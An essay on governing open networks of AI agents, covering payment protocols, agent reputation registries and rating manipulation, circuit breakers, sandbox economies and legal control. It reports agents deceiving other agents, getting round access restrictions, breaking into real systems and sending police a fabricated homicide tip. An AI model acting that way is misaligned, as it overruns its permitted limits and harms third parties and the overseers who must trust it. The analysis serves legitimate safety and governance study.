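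Even honest agents often failed. When the professor's Opus agent held a separate conversation with each assistant, it never booked a group meeting with three or more of them, because it couldn't combine their replies. When its conversations shared one memory, it succeeded in at least 90% of runs. Two GPT-5.4 agents sent an average of 162 messages when arranging a single meeting between two people, because they kept exchanging pleasantries after booking it.

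A dishonest agent could exploit the others' helpfulness. In one test, it falsely told another agent that a commitment had been cancelled. The trick worked in every run in which all agents used GPT-5.4 and in 20% to 30% of runs with Opus. However, the team had refined the attack on GPT-5.4. In another test, several students' agents each asked the professor's agent about a different weekday. The professor's agent named the events on the calendar in every run, so the students' agents could combine the answers into a schedule that none of them had asked for, as in rule (d).

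Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that would manage an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers:

1. **Identity.** The harness signs every message, so the recipient knows who sent it and for whom.
2. **Messaging.** Everyone in a group receives messages in the same order. Before an action that nobody can undo, the group first settles whose turn it is to speak.
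3. **Personal firewall.** The harness checks each incoming message's format. A separate, isolated language model then judges whether the sender has the authority to make the claim.
4. **Shared norms.** The agents agree on rules for the task. For the hinges, an offer might require an acceptance, a refusal or a counter-offer, and the conversation would end once the sale is complete.
5. **Institutions.** Each agent keeps a signed record that reveals tampering. Investigators can examine the records afterwards and revoke an offender's permissions, which the other agents' firewalls then enforce.

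The workshop can install a firewall on its own, but ordered messages and shared norms work only if the seller's agent uses them too. The fifth layer needs many more people to cooperate, including some to write the policies and judge the cases, and Chugh and colleagues leave that to future work. They have tested how agents fail without the harness, but not whether the harness prevents those failures. The firewall is the part most likely to fall short, because a message can fool the language model that checks it.

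### Paying a stranger

The workshop now has two payments to make, 1,200 euros for the hinges and perhaps two cents for the freight quote.

The hinge purchase could use Google's Agent Payments Protocol. According to *Provable Authority*, this protocol records the buyer's approval as a signed "mandate" and ties it to the transaction's contents with a hash, so the seller can't change the goods or the price unnoticed. Other researchers have added a check that lets each mandate work only once. These checks support rules (a) and (b), but they can't detect when a seller has talked the agent into a bad deal.

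Reid and colleagues suggest two further safeguards. Just before the sale, both agents would confirm the terms in a fixed format, because they may have understood a word like "delivery" differently. A cooling-off period would then give people time to cancel.

The fee on a card payment could easily exceed the price of the freight quote. The x402 protocol, named after the previously unused web status code 402 "Payment Required", handles such small purchases with stablecoins. The freight company's server replies to a request with its price, and the agent signs an authorisation for that amount. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

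Allen and colleagues note that cryptocurrency transfers are irreversible and that people can open accounts without identifying themselves. If the freight company takes the money and returns nonsense, the workshop can't reverse the payment and may not know whom to sue. Losing two cents this way hardly matters, but losing 1,200 euros would. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that the protocol "is not yet fully secure by construction". Separate services add refunds and escrow to x402, and *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites x402r for refunds and PayCrow for escrow.

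With escrow, a seller who cheats loses the payment, but somebody has to decide whether the seller cheated. If a buyer orders brass hinges, the carrier's records can show that a parcel arrived but not that it held the hinges. A blockchain can't decide this either. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) favour using blockchains for agents' identities and payments, but they accept in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a ledger can't determine whether information is true or a tool call is safe.

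Another option is to have paid auditors vote. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network in which programs, language models and human experts judge an AI's reasoning, with votes weighted by stake. The paper presents a proof that the network reaches correct verdicts even if 30% of participants are malicious. In the paper's tests, however, it was 72.4% accurate. An escrow service with that accuracy would pay the wrong party in more than a quarter of disputes. Stakes can discourage auditors from lying, but they don't prevent honest mistakes.

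### Ratings from earlier customers

After the hinges arrive, the workshop can rate the seller for later buyers. A bad seller then loses future business if buyers can trust the ratings.

Project NANDA, at MIT, is building a registry that many institutions would run together. It would record how accurate and punctual each agent is and how many incidents it has caused. These scores would come from agents' reports about one another. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could therefore collude to inflate them, and that no operator would be responsible for the result.

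ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has been live since 29 January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, and a second stores ratings. A third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but it had no confirmed deployment by mid-May. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all identity and rating records on three blockchains up to 13 May.

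| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file and a service address | Median cost of one rating | Reviewers flagged as linked | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | $0.055 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | $0.0042 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | $0.0027 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original source of money. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since a company might fund accounts for its real customers. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings.

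The standard's built-in summary is a plain average, and ratings can be almost any number. To move an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target t, an attacker needs one rating of

> (n + 1)t − nm.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. If the system rejected ratings outside 0 to 100, an attacker could still raise an average by adding perfect scores. Raising an average of m over n ratings to a target t takes n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings needs ten perfect scores to go from 80 to 90, but most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one to reach 90.

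The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can evade this rule by opening another account. Its designers warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect buyers to select reviewers they trust, but the services that were supposed to assess reviewers don't exist yet. There is also little to steal so far, since the median agent on Base, among those whose payments the researchers could trace, had received 70 cents.

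Xiong and colleagues recommend using median ratings, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment or link to a task. Requiring payment would stop the simplest fakes, but a seller can pay itself from a second account. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) explains that this costs almost nothing on x402, because the facilitator pays the fees, and that blockchain records don't show who controls a payment. Published counts of agent payments, which run as high as hundreds of millions, are doubtful for the same reason.

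A marketplace that takes a commission makes fake sales expensive. At 5%, a seller who fakes 10,000 euros of sales loses 500 euros. The marketplace could also sign a certificate of the seller's record, which the seller could show to buyers elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues describe such certificates and note that they are useful only to the extent that the buyer trusts the issuer.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes to make false identities useless instead of detecting them. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to others, and a group's influence can't exceed the total trust it has received from honest agents outside it. If those agents trust a fraudster's group with 300 euros in total, adding a thousand new identities to the group doesn't raise that limit. But an honest newcomer also starts with no trust, so it faces the same kind of initial disadvantage as newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's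 model.

### Monitoring and halting a whole network

Suppose thousands of purchasing agents, many of them built on the same model, read a rumour of a brass shortage and all order brass at once. Every agent has valid permission and stays below its cap, but the price triples within minutes. Only someone who can see many of the orders could recognise what is happening.

A marketplace's operator could monitor agents by mapping which ones influence which others. An open network has no operator between the agents, and Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure for such monitoring doesn't exist. A few companies can see part of the activity. A payment company sees orders but not the conversations behind them, and a cloud company sees only what happens on its own servers. These companies could combine their data, but they compete with one another and hold confidential customer information.

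Stopping the rush would require a circuit breaker, like the rule that suspends trading on stock exchanges after a sharp fall. The workshop can install one for its own agent, and a payment company can pause all the agents it serves. Halting agents across platforms is much harder. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone's business. If only some platforms halt, agents can move to the others. Anyone who knows what triggers the halt could also set it off deliberately to hurt a competitor.

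### Walled-off economies

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose reducing the damage by partly separating agents' markets from the human economy. They call the result a "sandbox economy". It can arise by design or by accident, and the boundary between the two economies can be more or less open. They expect a large agent economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy, unless someone intervenes.

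One possible barrier around a sandbox of AI agents is a special currency for the agents. If the exchange that converts it paid out at most 100,000 euros a day, a crash inside the sandbox could draw out only that much each day, although anyone holding the currency would still lose money. Within the sandbox, AI systems would watch for fraud, a second automated level could temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

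The sandbox can't be completely closed, because the workshop is buying real hinges with real euros. Agents could also trade outside it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor controls how separate the sandbox is from the wider economy. They suggest that regulators might revoke offenders' credentials or even make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Regulators would then be in charge of the sandbox, and its strength would depend on how well governments could enforce the ban.

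A small, purpose-built open agent network is due to open in Britain in early 2027, instead of the third quarter of 2026 as first planned. It is part of *Scaling Trust*, a £49.8 million research programme from the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a physical space called the Arena, agents will run organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Teams will compete for a prize fund of several million pounds. ARIA has so far published an initial specification.

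ARIA is also giving £2.4 million to CCTI, a research centre announced in November 2026. It wants a supplier's agent to be able to prove claims about its production, emissions or finances without revealing the confidential records behind them. Such a proof would show where a figure came from, but not that it is true.

The Arena could be the first large public test of whether agents with competing interests can use these tools safely. It will have an operator who can see what happens and stop it, so a design that succeeds there will still need a trial on a network without such an operator.

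## Whether the record carries over to AI agents

Most of the controls proposed for agents have precedents on older networks, where people used ratings, deposits, blocklists and signed records long before language models existed. But those networks connected people or simple programs, and researchers disagree about how much their history can predict about agents. Some expect law to fail and want rules built into protocols. Others would pressure agents' suppliers or let a network's members govern themselves.

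### Two gaps in the law's reach

Hu and Rong start from the way law works. A government tells somebody what to do and punishes disobedience. For this to succeed, the government must be able to identify a responsible person, detect violations and claim authority over that person. The person must also be able to change what the system does.

Decentralized AI can break this chain in two places. If someone launches an agent anonymously and the agent pays its own costs, the government may find no one to address. Hu and Rong call this the accountability gap. The incapacitation gap, which they illustrate with Tornado Cash, arises when the government finds the person responsible but that person can no longer alter or stop the system.

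They describe decentralized AI as six layers, each of which can be easy or hard to govern.

| Layer | Easiest to govern | Hardest to govern |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Only the developer can run it | Anyone can pass on altered copies |
| Training | One company's own machines | Strangers' machines working together |
| Compute | A large cloud company | Sealed hardware rented on an open market |
| Harness | The provider's own app | A program that changes its own settings |
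| Identity | A customer whose identity the provider has checked | An agent with no known person behind it |
| Ownership | One person or company can switch it off | Nobody can override it |

Governance can fail even if no layer reaches the right-hand column. For instance, an owner who loses a cloud account can move the same open-weight model and harness to a GPU rented on an open market. Hu and Rong say Spore.fun, whose agents had launched five generations of new agents, already combines all six layers.

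They therefore want rules that work even if nobody chooses to obey them, just as a barrier down the middle of a motorway keeps cars apart whether or not the drivers know the law. ERC-8183, a draft standard for hiring agents on Ethereum, applies this idea to payments by holding the customer's money in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. An agent that skips the evaluation doesn't get paid, so nobody has to find or fine it, and the rule works just as well when the agent has no known owner.

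### What an agent still has to buy

An agent with no known owner still needs a model, a computer and usually some way to receive money. People who favour pressure on intermediaries can therefore argue that if an agent needs all six layers, a government can stop it by blocking only one.

Whether this works depends on how easily the agent can replace a supplier. Suppose it relies on five suppliers, and each independently has a 50% chance of dropping it under pressure. The chance that all five keep serving it is about 3%. But if it can replace a lost supplier nine times out of ten, its chance of staying running rises to 77%.

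Hu and Rong acknowledge that sanctions sharply reduced use of the mixer Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied. An agent usually needs more from its suppliers than the mixer did. *Sovereign Agents* describes Truth Terminal, an agent that received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a token that was briefly worth $1 billion. No company could have blocked the Bitcoin payment, but the agent found its audience through a social media account, which the platform could have closed.

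Chips are another possible point of control. In 2024 Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that AI hardware suits regulation because officials can detect it, count it and keep it from particular buyers, and because very few companies can make it. Export rules can limit how much computing power a country or company acquires, but chips keep working for years after they are sold, so these rules can't stop a particular agent at short notice.

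### Ostrom's villages

The case for self-government draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared resources for centuries. Many economists had assumed that people who share a resource such as a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless a government or a private owner takes charge.

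In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half of the fine, which gave the official a reason to check. Checking was easy because it only required counting cows.

Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

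1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
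8. In a large system, small groups handle local matters and belong to larger groups that handle the rest.

In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found good support for most of these conditions.

Private BitTorrent trackers meet several of these conditions. They have a membership list, and their administrators watch members' upload-to-download ratios and warn members before expelling them. An open agent network fails the first condition, a defined membership, and that undermines others. If anyone can join under a new name, a monitor can't tell whether an offence is an agent's first, so a cheat may receive the mild first penalty every time.

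Supporters of self-government can reply that agents' owners should form smaller groups with real boundaries. For example, hardware sellers could set up an association, check who its members are and deal with complaints. This would fit Ostrom's conditions well, but it wouldn't protect the workshop when its agent buys from someone outside the association. Hu and Rong consider Ostrom's ideas a possible way to make protocols legitimate, provided that power doesn't return to a few participants.

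Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue for governing the environment that agents share. In their example, a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. On the next trip, fewer captains may turn back. Bariach and Law expect well-behaved agents to lose out to less scrupulous ones in the same way. They still want developers to train safe models, but they would put equal effort into the incentives that agents face when they interact.

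The example is persuasive about incentives, and it also suggests a remedy that the essay's opening leaves out. If the fish market refuses any catch from closed waters, the ten boats gain nothing. With agents, mostly the owners will respond to the incentives, by switching to a model that refuses less. There is little evidence of this so far because agents owned by strangers rarely trade with one another.

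### What is harder with agents

Exclusion hurts people when they lose something they can't easily rebuild. Members expelled from a private tracker lose years of credit, and users of a blocked Mastodon server lose followers. But an agent's owner can copy its model, harness and memory to a new name within minutes, losing only the old name's reputation. It is also unclear what other participants should ban. Banning one running copy achieves little, and banning the underlying model shuts out innocent owners, much as blocking a Mastodon server shuts out innocent users.

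Much of the harm that agents can do also depends on what their messages mean. When an agent lies to a seller or talks another agent into a bad deal, the message can't be checked against an original, the way BitTorrent's pieces and Tor's web pages could. Reid and colleagues add that agents might hide signals to one another in ordinary text, or drift into ways of communicating that people can't follow.

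The speed of AI agents is also a problem. Tor's authorities publish a new list every hour, which is faster than most of the older networks, but an agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions in that time. Human review is impractical even at a slower pace. If a thousand agents each take 100 actions a day and each action takes a minute to review, checking them all requires more than 200 full-time reviewers. Spammers were also fast, but email providers coped by letting software make nearly all the decisions.

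Automatic filters are much less reassuring when a single violation defeats the rule's purpose. Suppose a filter stops 99% of requests for help with a dangerous task, and an attacker tries 300 independent rewordings. The chance that at least one gets through is about 95%. A company that hosts the model can notice the failed attempts and close the account, but nobody can do that if the attacker runs the model on a private machine.

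### What hosted models make easier

An agent that uses a hosted model sends every request to a company, which can refuse it, record it or close the account. Neither Napster's successors nor Tor relied on a company with these powers, so whether their record carries over to agents depends heavily on the share of agents that use hosted models. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for that share.

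On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through a service their developer controls or licenses. The next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But open-weight models often run on a company's servers too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. Neither figure separates agents from other uses.

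One reason to rent is the size of the models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. The home machine in Hu and Rong's example, a Mac Mini, runs a model with 27 billion parameters. People who want the best open-weight models therefore mostly need a data centre, or at least very expensive equipment. Governments can make demands of a host, but a host is a weaker point of control than a closed model's developer, because a customer whom Fireworks turns away can run the same model with another host.

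Refusals by the leading companies also matter only until an open-weight model can do the same job. On general tests, this takes about three to four months:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.
- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in early 2026.
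- Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The lag looks longer for hacking skills. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the British government's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* analyzed 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

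If closed models can first carry out a certain kind of break-in in January, an open-weight model may therefore be able to do it between April and November. Defenders can use that time to fix the software flaws involved. The delay helps much less with dangers that nobody can fix within a year. A government could try to stop the release of new open-weight models, but Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban in one country would also not cover developers elsewhere, and the companies behind Kimi and GLM, another leading series, are Chinese.

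Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which nobody could do with Napster's users. One round of training affects every agent built on the model. Most owners will probably leave the refusals in place, just as most BitTorrent users left the default settings alone. But the owners who remove them from open-weight models are likely to include the ones who cause the most trouble.

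AI also makes moderation much cheaper. IFTAS's shared scanner received 3.9 million Fediverse posts in 26 weeks. If the average post is 200 tokens long and a small language model costs 10 cents per million tokens, reading all of them would cost about $78. Cheap reading wouldn't have saved the scanner, because it searched for illegal images, and most of its cost was legal advice and human review. A cheap moderator can also be as crude as the classifier that researchers used on Moltbook, and if it runs on the same model as the agents it checks, a trick that fools them may also fool the moderator.

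### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's own tests show how much control a model's provider has in practice. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

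Anthropic told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model wrote in a form that it "may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

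A real witness could have sent nearly the same words, so no filter could have detected the lie from the text alone. A harness could easily have enforced a cruder rule, such as a ban on submitting any form, but that would also have blocked many harmless tasks.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police first heard of it on 7 October, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour.

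The company could stop all these tests with one decision, but it took more than two months to learn that it had a reason to. The only control that worked in time was on the recipient's side, where the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

An earlier investigation was similar. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as severe. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed the intrusions until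 Anthropic told them, according to eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured*.

No one could search an open network that way, because its members' records are scattered and some members keep none. These were also Anthropic's own tests. Even a provider has less to search when customers are involved, because some business customers have contracts under which it doesn't keep their conversations.

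### Who writes the protocol

Rules built into a protocol would avoid such delays, since a forbidden step would fail. But somebody has to write the protocol, other people have to adopt it, and anyone who dislikes a rule can fork the software, which means copying it and taking the rule out.

Ethereum's users once changed its supposedly unchangeable record, but they couldn't make everyone accept the change. In June 2016, a thief took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a contract on the blockchain. The contract's code allowed the withdrawal. A month later, most users adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

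Hu and Rong recognise both problems. Agents may move to networks with looser rules, much as Bitcoin miners left China after its 2021 ban, and the people who design protocols may gain power without being accountable to anyone. They reply that governments would have far fewer people to deal with. Chip makers, the maintainers of blockchain software and certification bodies can all be identified and located, even if the agents' owners can't. This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot to supporters of pressure on intermediaries, because the builders become the new intermediaries and governments still have to specify in law what they must build.

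Users of a fork can also lose contact with people on the main network. Anyone can write an email program that ignores Google's rules for bulk senders, but its messages won't reliably reach Gmail's users. A protocol rule can therefore bind people who need the main network. It works best when one side of each exchange wants the rule kept, as a buyer does when a seller might alter an order. It works badly for rule (c), on forbidden tasks, because both sides may want the task done. For example, someone who sells stolen passwords and someone who buys them can trade on a fork because they need only each other.

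The two Ethereum standards that Hu and Rong discuss have this weakness. ERC-8004 gives agents a registered identity, which Hu and Rong write makes unidentified action impossible. That is true only for actions that require registration. An unregistered agent can still send an email or call a tool, and a registered identity may not be traceable to a person. ERC-8183 leaves the judgement to an evaluator, and two parties colluding in a crime can appoint a friend as the evaluator.

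Hu and Rong set four ethical conditions for protocols. People should have a legitimate way to authorise the rules, be able to challenge them and understand what they do, and no group should be able to use them to dominate others. The conditions can conflict. Nobody can seize control of a protocol that can't be changed, but nobody can correct its harmful rules either. Giving a committee the power to change the protocol lets it repair mistakes, but a government or a rich participant can then put pressure on the committee.
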